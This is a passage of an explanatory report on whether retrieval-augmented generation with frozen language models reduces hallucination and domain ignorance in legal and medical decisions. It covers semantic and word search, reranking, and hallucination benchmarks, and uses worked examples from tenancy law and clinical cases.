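# Retrieval Without Fine-Tuning: Does It Reduce Hallucination and Domain Ignorance in High-Stakes Decisions?

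## How retrieval supplies knowledge to a model whose weights stay fixed

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model information when it answers a question. A search program finds the passages in a collection of texts that are most relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. The collection, or knowledge base, can hold statutes, clinical guidelines, past cases or a firm's own files. The model does not have to change, so a hospital or a law office can choose the documents for a model that another company built.

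Interest in retrieval comes largely from two weaknesses of language models. They hallucinate, meaning they present statements as fact that neither the given sources nor the facts support. They also show domain ignorance, meaning they lack facts or rules that a practitioner in the field would know or look up. These are different errors, but many people expect retrieval to fix both. Whether it does in fields like law and medicine depends on several separate conditions, which follow from how retrieval works.

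### Weights, prompts and the context window

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength, or weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the first stage of training, pre-training, as exposure to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Whatever the model retains about contract law or drug doses is spread across a great many weights, so an editor cannot find and correct a fact as they could in a document.

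Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on additional examples, such as a large set of radiological images. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged. It consists of the instructions, the question, and any added documents that the model receives for one answer.

The context window limits the total length of all this text. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows*, the window is a kind of working memory, separate from the model's training data, and the model's own response counts towards the limit. RAG in its now common form supplies knowledge only by placing retrieved text in this window.

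### From documents to an answer

Someone first has to choose the documents, because the system can't retrieve a guideline that isn't in its collection. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) built a typical medical system on PubMed (a database of biomedical papers), Wikipedia, clinical guidelines, textbooks and StatPearls (a medical reference work).

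The builder then splits the documents into passages, because a whole textbook would take up too much of the prompt and search works better when each passage covers one topic. The default length in OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide to the company's search service, is 800 tokens, with each passage repeating the last 400 tokens of the one before. The overlap lowers the risk that a cut separates a rule from its exception.

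Next, an embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. This model is separate from the one that writes the answer, usually much smaller, and trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. OpenAI's file search tool uses lists of 256 numbers by default. The system computes the lists once, ahead of time, and stores them in an index. When a question arrives, the same embedding model, or a second one trained alongside it, turns the question into a list of the same length.

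Semantic search means finding passages by how close their embeddings lie to that of the query, whatever words they share. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity: treat the two lists as arrows in space and take the cosine of the angle between them. For a query q and a passage d,

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The numerator, the dot product, is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The length ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in q. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles.

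This example uses invented embeddings of only three numbers each. A tenant asks, "When must my landlord return the deposit?", and the question's embedding is q = (1, 2, 2). Passage A, from a tenancy statute, is "The lessor shall repay the security within thirty days," with embedding (2, 1, 2). Passage B, from a banking statute, is "The bank shall return a deposit on demand," with embedding (4, 4, −2).

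- For A, the dot product is 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8. Both arrows have length 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89.
- For B, the dot product is 1×4 + 2×4 + 2×(−2) = 8. The lengths are 3 and 6, so the cosine is 8/18, or about 0.44.

Passage A ranks first even though it shares no substantive words with the question and B shares two. Their dot products with the question happen to be equal, so A ranks higher only because the scores are divided by vector length. Some systems, including the original RAG, rank by the dot product alone and would score A and B as a tie.

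OpenAI's guide has a similar example with real embeddings, comparing two sentences with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 0% on shared words and 65% on cosine similarity, while one about eating a moon cake scores 40% and 28%. The vendor chose this example itself, and semantic search also fails in characteristic ways.

The system keeps the k highest-ranked passages (the top-k). Kim and colleagues set k at 16. The file search tool passes at most 20 passages to the model by default, or 16,000 tokens at 800 tokens each. Ranking is relative, so the system returns the closest passages in the collection even if none is close to the question. A builder can set a minimum score, but the tool's default is zero.

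Finally, the system puts the passages and the question into one prompt, often with an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them, and the model generates its answer. Many systems add steps, such as rewriting the query before the search or reordering the passages after it.

### From joint training to an untouched model

Programs that search first and then answer are older than today's chatbots. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey by Liu, Abayakoon and Hussain, traces them to question-answering systems such as DrQA, which found documents by matching terms and then used a neural network to read them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave RAG its name and combined search with a model that writes its own sentences.

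They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Their answering model was BART, which has 400 million parameters (the numbers, mostly weights, that training sets). In one version of the system, the probability of an answer y to a question x was a sum over the top-k passages z:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p_η(z | x) × p_θ(y | x, z)

The first factor is the search's score for the passage, and the second is the probability that BART gives the answer given that passage. Training raised the probability of the correct answers in a set of question-and-answer pairs. Nobody labelled the right passages for this stage. Instead, a passage's search score rose during training if the passage made the correct answer more likely. Training changed both the query's embedding model (part of η) and BART itself (θ). Only the passage embeddings stayed fixed, because updating them repeatedly would have taken a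 lot of computation. So the original RAG was not a frozen system, and Lewis and colleagues presented it as a recipe for fine-tuning.

The system performed well by the standards of 2020. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, it matched the reference answer exactly 44.5% of the time, against 34.5% for T5-11B, a far larger model that relied only on its weights. A smaller experiment is more relevant to law and medicine. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the system who held each position, using a Wikipedia index from one date or the other. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When index and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. Swapping the collection changed the answers with no further training, which is what a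 lawyer needs when a legislature amends a statute, but it also means that an out-of-date collection will produce out-of-date answers.

The system still drew on knowledge stored in its weights. On Natural Questions, it answered correctly in 11.8% of cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer.

*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) compared chat models trained with and without retrieval on conversations about Wikipedia topics. Researchers from the same laboratory rated 100 model responses on topics absent from the training conversations, counting a response as hallucinated if some of it was factually incorrect or mixed ideas together. Without retrieval, 68.2% of BART's responses were hallucinated, compared with 7.9% to 21.5% with retrieval, depending on the design. One response without retrieval gave the French footballer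 Thierry Henry's birth year as 1931 and listed him as a player for England's youth teams; the versions with retrieval correctly gave his birth year as 1977. However, the best design's hallucination rate rose from 7.9% to 19.8% when it received 25 passages instead of 5.

A drop of that size helps explain why people came to regard retrieval as a remedy for hallucination, but it is weak evidence about a frozen model that is only given passages in its prompt, because all the models in the study had been trained for the task. The models were also small by present standards, the topics were things like footballers and singers, and the raters worked in the laboratory that ran the study.

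That simpler arrangement took over as models grew. Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, put results from Google Search into the prompts of large models, together with a few worked examples. The models with web text answered better than models of similar or even larger size without it. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, reduced the method to its minimum. They put a retrieved passage in front of the text and changed nothing else:

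without retrieval: p_θ(next token | text so far)

with retrieval: p_θ(next token | retrieved passage + text so far)

The weights θ are identical in the two lines. Even with an ordinary word-matching search, retrieval let a model with 6.7 billion parameters predict text as well as one from the same family with 66 billion. On a collection of court opinions, retrieval lowered the perplexity of the largest version of GPT-2 (an early OpenAI model) from 8.0 to 6.4. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token of real text. However, a model can get better at predicting the wording of court opinions without stating the law more accurately.

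*REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) showed that retrieval could improve a frozen model's accuracy on exam questions. The system put each retrieved passage in a separate prompt, so the passages did not all have to fit in the small context windows of the time. It ran the model once per prompt and averaged the predictions, giving more weight to passages closer to the question. With ten Wikipedia passages per question, the accuracy of OpenAI's Codex rose from 68.3% to 71.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, including law.

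*Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024) warned that models trained without retrieval often struggle to use added text, which is a drawback of freezing the model. The warning concerned the models of that period, and the technique has still become an ordinary product feature. For example, the "projects" feature of Anthropic's chatbot uses RAG to load only relevant content into the context window, according to the company's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans*.

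### What "without fine-tuning" covers

A frozen model is one whose weights stay the same for the task at hand. "Without fine-tuning" means that the model that writes the answer is frozen. That model has still been trained, and developers of commercial chat models normally fine-tune them in several ways before release.

Other parts of the system may well have been trained for the field, even though the language model was not. Ram and colleagues tested off-the-shelf search and also trained a reranker, a small network that reorders the passages after the search. Shi and colleagues trained the embedding model using the frozen language model, scoring each passage by how much more probable it made the correct continuation of a text. Averaged over eight models, retrieval improved text prediction by 4.7% with an off-the-shelf embedding model and by 7.7% with the trained one. A good part of the benefit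 to the frozen model therefore came from training the embedding model.

In medicine, Kim and colleagues searched with MedCPT, a model specialised for biomedical text. In an improved version of their system, they added a filter for irrelevant passages, fine-tuned on medical experts' judgments of relevance. This system fits the definition of "without fine-tuning" because the answering models stayed unchanged, but the filter reflects some of the experts' judgment about what matters in a case. If the system does better than a plain one, the gain shows that a frozen model can benefit from expert labels used to train the filter, but not that a frozen model with general-purpose search would have been enough.

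### Why people want it, and what makes a decision high-stakes

Cost was an early reason not to fine-tune. Shi and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, took 72 specialised processors at $15,000 each, or more than a million dollars of hardware. This reason has since weakened. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one large model on the outputs of another. In 2023, many of the best models were also available only through an online interface that offered no fine-tuning. Some companies now sell fine-tuning as a service, but customers of a closed model still cannot access its weights. Retrieval doesn't require that access, because anyone who can send a prompt can add passages to it.

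In law and medicine, the stronger reasons for using retrieval are that rules change and that someone has to justify the result. Kim and colleagues point to an evaluation in which six leading models did poorly on questions about newly approved drugs. With RAG, a hospital can replace a withdrawn guideline the same afternoon. Clinicians also need credible evidence for a recommendation, and a RAG system can show the passages it retrieved so that readers can open the source and check. The passages show what text the model received, but they don't establish that the answer follows from it.

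Liu and colleagues name legal reasoning and clinical decision-making among the high-stakes domains where verifiable and traceable information is paramount. A decision is high-stakes when a mistake can do someone serious harm that is hard to undo. A prosecutor choosing between a charge of theft and one of robbery makes such a decision, because the choice can determine whether the defendant goes to prison and for how long. So does a doctor deciding whether to give a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug, which can restore blood flow if a clot has blocked a vessel but can kill the patient if the vessel is bleeding.

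Both decisions require more than reciting a rule. The prosecutor needs the statutory definition of robbery, which a search can supply, but must then judge whether a hard tug at a handbag counts as force.

### The argument in five premises

The case for using RAG in high-stakes decisions rests on five premises that lead from a missing fact to a good decision. Each premise depends on the ones before it, so small weaknesses compound. If each premise held in 90% of the cases where the earlier ones held, all five would hold in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of cases. Some of the other 41% could still end well, because the model may answer correctly from its weights alone or a person may catch a mistake, but those successes would not be due to retrieval.

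1. The error comes from missing knowledge: with the right fact or rule to hand, the model would have answered correctly.
2. The search finds the passage that holds this knowledge and ranks it among the top-k.
3. The model uses that passage when it writes the answer, and neither overlooks it nor relies on an irrelevant one.
4. The answer is then true, and the passage supports it.
5. A true, supported answer leads to a good decision.

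## Hallucination, ignorance and poor judgment are different errors

Retrieval can repair an error only if a missing fact or rule caused it. Testing the first premise therefore requires separating hallucination, ignorance and poor judgment, which can look the same to someone who receives a bad answer.

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact without support. Domain ignorance is a gap in what the model knows. It need not produce a wrong answer, because the model can abstain, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge or evidence. Poor judgment is a fault in a decision, and a model can show it even if every sentence it writes is true. Expert judgment is the ability to see which facts and rules matter in a case, weigh them and decide, including when no rule applies or the rules conflict.

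*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of hallucination in law, medicine, research and coding, includes a sample legal question that shows the difference. A mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. The defence wants a witness to testify that, the night before, the mechanic talked about going to visit his mother a thousand miles away. American courts generally exclude hearsay (out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert), but they admit statements of what a speaker intended to do.

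- **Ignorance:** the model does not know the exception for statements of intention.
- **Hallucination:** it cites a Supreme Court case barring such testimony, and no such case exists.
- **Poor judgment:** it explains the exception correctly and advises the defence to call the witness, although the file shows that the mother told police her son never came.

The medical example comes from Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*. A clinician asks for a translation of a patient leaflet that recommends loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for a fever of 38.5 °C. Loperamide is unsafe when diarrhoea comes with fever or infection.

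- **Ignorance:** the model does not know this.
- **Hallucination:** it adds that a national guideline recommends loperamide for feverish patients, and no guideline does.
- **Poor judgment:** it can recite the danger when asked, but it translates the leaflet without a warning because it does not connect the fever in one line with the drug in another.

Retrieval is meant to fix ignorance by supplying information the model lacks. It may also prevent hallucination when the model would otherwise invent a case or guideline to fill a gap. It helps less with poor judgment, when the model already has the rule but fails to recognize that it matters. Cruz and Rey-Blanco cite a 2025 evaluation in Britain's National Health Service in which a model reviewing patients' medicines detected every clinical issue but completely resolved only 46.9%. Its main failing was applying guidelines inflexibly, without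 regard to the patient.

### One answer, several verdicts

The tenancy example shows that an answer can have one of these errors without the others. The retrieved passage gives a landlord thirty days to repay the deposit. Suppose the legislature has since cut this to fourteen days and nobody has updated the knowledge base. A model that answers "thirty days" is faithful to its source but wrong. A model that learned the new rule in training might answer "fourteen days" and cite the retrieved passage, so its claim would be true but its citation would contradict it. And if the tenant rents a shop while the statute covers only homes, even an up-to-date answer applies the rule to a case it doesn't cover.

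Fan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of citation failure. In a reference failure, the source does not exist or the model identifies it wrongly. In a content failure, the source is real but does not support the model's claim. Their example is a claim that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the citation details are right, but SimpleQA was designed to have answers that do not change over time. A reader who only checks that the paper exists would miss the error.

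Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define it as a plausible falsehood, so they judge output against the facts. Studies of summarisation usually compare the output with the given text. Fan and colleagues call a claim a hallucination if neither the documents in the prompt nor the knowledge in the model's weights supports it. They exclude faulty reasoning, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the retrieval of irrelevant documents. *Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework that does not consider truth. Under this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia.

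The table shows how three of these tests apply to the tenant's question, assuming that the law grants no interest on deposits and that no source mentions any.

| Answer | Contrary to the facts? | Contrary to the given text? | Unsupported by any source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Within thirty days" | Yes | No | No |
| "Within fourteen days" | No | Yes | No |
| "With 5% interest" | Yes | No | Yes |

Each test flags a different set of answers. A vendor who compares answers only with the retrieved text could truthfully report that "thirty days" was not a hallucination, even though it gives the tenant the wrong date. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless readers know how hallucination was defined.

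### Why models guess

Ignorance turns into hallucination when a model guesses instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They trace such guesses to both stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate the distribution of a large body of text, and they prove that this leads to errors even if every training sentence is true. The proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Take a test made up half of true statements from the training distribution and half of falsehoods picked at random. Use the language model as the judge, so that a statement passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible falsehoods. Then

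err ≥ 2 × err_valid − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, err_valid is the share of the test it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the probability the model gives to all the statements that pass and their probability in the training distribution. Pre-training tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by rescaling them.

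A question about one person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If the model misjudges 20% of the test and δ is zero, at least 39% of its statements about birthdays will be false. Birthdays are hard because they follow no pattern from which a model could infer one it has not seen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has only been pre-trained to be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts. An obscure local ruling or a rare side effect probably resembles a birthday in this respect. Hallucination is still avoidable, since a program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

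Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. But they judge it by tests that mostly give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess that is right with probability p earns p points on average and an abstention earns none, so the model should always guess to maximize its score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and one gave partial credit.

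They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 60% sure of a drug dose would expect 0.6 points from guessing under ordinary scoring, but 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points under this rule.

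The argument also applies to systems with retrieval, because filling one knowledge gap does not remove the incentive to guess about others. If the search finds the tenancy statute, the model no longer has to guess the deadline. But if the tenant then asks about interest and no passage mentions it, ordinary scoring still favours a guess. The proof shows which strategy earns the most points on a test, but not how much of the hallucination in a particular product comes from that incentive. Experiments are also needed to measure how often models abstain when the retrieved evidence is insufficient.

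### Knowing more without hallucinating less

If hallucination were only a symptom of ignorance, the models that know most would hallucinate least. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test that measures the two separately. It originally had 6,000 short factual questions in six domains, including law and health. The models get no documents or tools, and the instructions tell them that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A grading model sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). Two of the resulting measures are

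hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, not among all its answers. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), the company behind the test, reported 67.2% accuracy for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a record at the time, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Out of 1,000 questions, that is 672 the model got right and 328 it did not. It gave wrong answers to about 238 of those 328, or about 24% of all questions. Its predecessor, Fable 5, had 65.4% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, or about 654 right answers and 220 wrong ones. The newer model gave about 18 more right answers per 1,000 questions and about 18 more wrong ones, so the net score did not change.

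The company has since removed the questions that had become too easy. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as of 1 November 2026, Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, at 54 to Fable 5.1's 46. Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly, compared with about 22% wrongly for Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Performance on the test and hallucination rate can also rise together within a model family. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by 7 points on this test, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

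Because the hallucination rate counts abstentions in its denominator, it can rise when a model learns more. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%. If it learns the answers to ten of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 20/30, or 67%. A model that declines everything has a rate of zero and a net score of zero, and that net score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested. The rate is useful only alongside accuracy, and neither figure measures how a model behaves when given a relevant passage.

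### Checking claims and scoring decisions

Long answers need a different method, because one reply about a treatment may contain twenty statements. Researchers usually have a language model split the answer into claims and check each one. SAFE, an established tool, runs web searches for each claim and judges it from short search-result snippets. These snippets can omit a table or footnote needed to judge the claim correctly.

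Fan and colleagues built a checker that opens the cited sources, including PDFs. It searches up to five times per claim, selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text, and gives separate verdicts on the reference and the content. The hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that fail on either count. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The checker matched their consensus on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content verdicts, while SAFE matched 81.8% of content verdicts. The postgraduates agreed with each other on content 92.5% of the time. The trial included no legal or medical answers.

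Claim-by-claim checking also misses omissions, so the translated leaflet without its warning could get a perfect score. It also counts every claim equally, so a fatal dosing error lowers the score only as much as a wrong publication year.

To catch omissions, graders score the finished work against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain or avoid. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of 120 legal tasks in which one material hallucination reduces a task's score to zero, even if the work meets every other criterion. Rubric scoring comes closer to measuring what a client cares about, but readers can't tell from a low score whether ignorance, invention or poor judgment caused it. A model can also reach the right decision by luck.

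The result also depends on the grader. Cruz and Rey-Blanco shortened their medical system's answers from an average of 4,383 characters to 2,789. Its score rose from 61.7 to 62.7 out of 100 when GPT-5.4 graded the answers, but fell from 67.7 to 65.9 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Testing the components separately helps locate a fault. Google DeepMind (2025) publishes separate scores for knowledge stored in a model's weights, use of search and faithfulness to a given text.

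### How much of the error is missing knowledge?

Some errors clearly don't come from missing information. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The word was in the prompt, so a search would not have helped. A related model that spelled the word out letter by letter counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues class the miscount as a hallucination that contradicts the prompt, while Fan and colleagues would call it a reasoning error.

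Cruz and Rey-Blanco offer one of the few numerical estimates of how often failures in professional work come from missing knowledge. Their system gives general-purpose models tools such as PubMed and web search, without fine-tuning. They tested it on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's set of 525 cases drawn from clinicians' conversations with a chatbot, each graded against a rubric. The best version scored 62.7 out of 100, and 80 of its replies scored zero. They report that 62.8% of zero-scoring cases were "true knowledge gaps", in which the rubric required something that the model "did not reliably contain or retrieve". One example is the Surgical Apgar score, which predicts complications after an operation.

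The 62.8% figure is less reliable than its precision suggests. It appears in a passage on future work, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco do not say who classified the cases, by what criteria, or whether anyone checked the results. It does not match a whole number of cases out of either the 80 zeros or the previous version's 83, so it apparently comes from another set. Elsewhere they attribute all 80 zeros to missing knowledge. Both work for the company that sells the system, and they use the figure to argue for adding a collection of guidelines to it.

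The category is also too broad to test the first premise. "Contain or retrieve" combines knowledge that the model lacked with knowledge that its search tools failed to find. A model may also know the Surgical Apgar score but not recognize that the case calls for it, which is a failure of judgment. Asking the model about the score directly would distinguish ignorance from poor judgment, but the paper reports no such check. Deductions for harmful content and length can also lower a model's score.

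Even if the 62.8% estimate is accurate, it covers only a minority of the lost points. The 80 zeros account for about 15 of the 37 points by which the system fell short of a perfect score, and replies that earned partial credit account for the rest. Cruz and Rey-Blanco themselves expect guideline retrieval to add 3 to 5 points, or roughly a tenth of the shortfall. Missing knowledge is plausibly a common cause of complete failure in these medical cases, but the 62.8% figure is not a sound basis for planning a system. A direct test would give the same model the missing passage and grade its answer again.

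## Finding the right passage: semantic search and query rewriting

The second premise is that the search finds the passage with the knowledge the model lacks. Otherwise, retrieval can't supply that knowledge. The usual measure is the hit rate, the share of questions for which the needed passage is among the top k results. A lawyer or doctor needs the passage that applies to the case, which may not be the one closest in meaning to the query.

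### Why the closest passage may not apply

Suppose a tenant moves out of a flat in November 2025, owing no rent, and later asks when the landlord had to return the deposit. The deadline at the time was thirty days. The legislature then cut it to fourteen days for tenancies that end in 2026 or later. A collection of housing law might contain these five passages:

| Passage | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
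| "The lessor shall repay the security within fourteen days." | No, this is the 2026 version |
| "The lessor shall repay the security within ten days." | No, this is the law of the next province |
| "The lessor of a shop shall repay the security within sixty days." | No, the tenant rented a flat |
| "The lessor need not repay the security while rent is unpaid." | No, the tenant owes nothing |
| "The lessor shall repay the security within thirty days." | Yes |

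The passages have nearly the same wording, so their embeddings will lie close together, and the cosine formula has no separate term for a date or a place. If k is 3, the search may well leave out the only passage that applies. The exception for unpaid rent would decide the case if the tenant owed rent, but a tenant who has never heard of the exception has no reason to mention rent in the question. Criminal codes and drug references also contain many similarly worded passages. Robbery is roughly theft plus force or a threat, so the two definitions overlap heavily, and the entries for two drugs of the same class may differ mainly in the dose.

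Semantic search has trouble with negation even when the query makes clear which passage it needs. In *Reproducing NevIR*, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) tested search methods on pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as whether a box is locked or unlocked. Each pair comes with two queries, one for each document, and a method scores only if it ranks the right document first for both. Random ordering would score 25%. Fifteen of the sixteen embedding models scored lower, including the larger of OpenAI's two, at 22.6%. Models can score below chance because one that overlooks the negation ranks the same document first for both queries and so fails the pair.

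Newer embedding models still have this weakness. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit documents so that each supported the opposite of one of its original claims. In one edited document, a child's white blood cell count "often remains elevated" after an infection instead of returning to normal. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, two recent embedding models scored the original above its opposite in 58% and 56% of pairs, not much better than chance. Treating the two alike may be reasonable for a query that only names the topic, but it becomes dangerous when only one of them fits into the top-k.

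Dates are easier to handle, because a system can store them alongside the text. The standard rate of French corporate tax fell from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% in 2022, in four cuts, all under the same article number. In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) asked eleven models 209 questions about less familiar figures in the tax code as they stood on a given date. With only the current code to retrieve from, the models gave the right article and figure 2.7% of the time, compared with 3.0% without retrieval. The questions were chosen because the current code no longer contains their answers, so the choice of questions largely guaranteed this failure. The more informative result is the 98.3% accuracy of a second system, which also indexed old versions, searched for the article, and then looked up the version in force on the date in the question.

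Those questions stated the date, and 84% of them also gave the article number. In a real dispute, someone has to work out which date counts. According to *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), the law in force at the time of the relevant events usually governs, even if the dispute arises after an amendment, but a newer rule can sometimes apply to earlier events, for example where it better protects the parties' rights. Courts can also change what a provision means while its text stays the same. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that a system would need to record when, and for whom, each such ruling changed the law. A date filter helps a great deal, but only after a lawyer has settled these points.

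Retrieval systems confuse similar documents just as they confuse similar rules. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) reports that in a test on 362 contracts, over 95% of the retrieved passages came from the wrong contract. Contracts share standard clauses, so a passage can match the question perfectly but come from an agreement between other parties. If the system can identify which contract the user means, it can search only that one.

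Finally, people often describe their cases at length, and the details can outweigh the question in the embedding. In the earlier example with invented embeddings, the tenant's short question was (1, 2, 2) and the tenancy statute was (2, 1, 2). Their cosine was 0.89, while a clause about noisy pets, at (−2, 2, 1), has a cosine of only 0.44 with the question. Suppose the tenant instead writes a paragraph about the dog, the neighbours' complaints and the landlord's two letters, and mentions the deposit in the last line. The embedding represents the whole paragraph, so it might shift to (−1, 2, 2). The cosine with the statute then falls to 0.44, the cosine with the pet clause rises to 0.89, and the pet clause ranks first.

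*CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on Canadian court decisions in which one query came from someone whose former partner kept entering their home, even after the police had been involved. Two of the systems retrieved a murder case in which police officers had entered a suspect's trailer without permission. Both texts involve police and an unwelcome entry into a home, but in the murder case the police were the ones who entered, and the legal issue is different.

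### Word search, hybrid search and reranking

The oldest alternative is to match words. BM25, the standard method, adds up a score for every query word t that appears in a document d:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the document, and L is the document's length divided by the average length. IDF, or inverse document frequency, is large for words that few documents contain, so "lessor" counts for more than "the". The constant k₁, often set near 1.2, controls how much repetition matters, and b, often set near 0.75, controls how much length matters. With k₁ at 1.2, ten appearances of a word in a document of average length count only about twice as much as one.

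BM25 is good at finding an exact name, such as an article number or a drug. It can't connect "deposit" with "security", and for the tenant's short question it would rank the banking statute from the earlier example above the tenancy statute. It also can't handle negation. TF-IDF, a simpler word-matching method, scored only 2% in the tests by van den Elsen and colleagues. Abrishamchian and colleagues found that BM25 preferred the unedited document in 84% of the pairs with the smallest edits, which they count as better discrimination than the embedding models showed. But the queries in that test didn't specify which version was wanted. The edits probably removed words that the documents shared with the query, which would lower a BM25 score regardless of meaning.

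Hybrid search runs both methods and merges their results. A BM25 score and a cosine are on different scales, so adding them makes little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only the positions:

score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d in each list)

The constant 60 is customary, and it keeps a single first place from outweighing everything else. Suppose the two searches rank three passages for the tenant's short question as follows:

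| Passage | Rank by meaning | Rank by words | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government leaflet on getting a deposit back | 2 | 2 | 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.0323 |
| Tenancy statute | 1 | 4 | 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.0320 |
| Banking statute | 6 | 1 | 1/66 + 1/61 = 0.0315 |

The leaflet comes first because both methods rank it fairly high, and the banking statute drops from first place in the word search to last of the three. Fusion works well when each method finds relevant passages the other misses, but if one method is simply worse, including it makes the combined ranking worse.

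Both outcomes occur in legal search. Cymbler and colleagues fused BM25 with a specially trained embedding model, and the top five results included the right version of the article for 99% of questions, most of which named the article. In the Canadian test by Zhao and colleagues, BM25 found only 19.3% of the listed relevant decisions in its top ten, the best system found 45.6%, and hybrid search did worse than semantic search alone. Half of the questions in that test imitated those of lay people, who seldom use a court's vocabulary. The absolute figures need some caution because a question can have many relevant precedents and the list omitted some. Legal experts who checked the results for 30 queries found relevant decisions that the test had counted as errors.

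A reranker processes the query and a passage together, so it can detect a mismatch such as "flat" in the query and "shop" in the passage. An embedding model processes them separately and must compress each passage before the question is known. Reranking can't be done in advance, however, and running it on millions of passages for every question would be too slow. Systems therefore use a fast search to produce a shortlist and rerank only that. Zhao and colleagues retrieved four times as many results as they needed and kept the best quarter.

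On the negation pairs, the best dedicated reranker scored 65.2%, and OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model prompted to rank the documents, scored 77.3%. But a reranker cannot recover a passage that the first search left off the shortlist, and the gains in complete systems are uneven. Zhao and colleagues found that reranking helped some embedding models and not others. *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (2026) tested search on Ontario's tenancy act with 27 questions. A small embedding model put the governing section in the top ten for 88.9% of them, and a larger one with a reranker did so for 85.2%, a difference of one question. When the search missed the governing section, the answering model cited a real but wrong section nearby on a similar topic.

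### How much one embedding can represent

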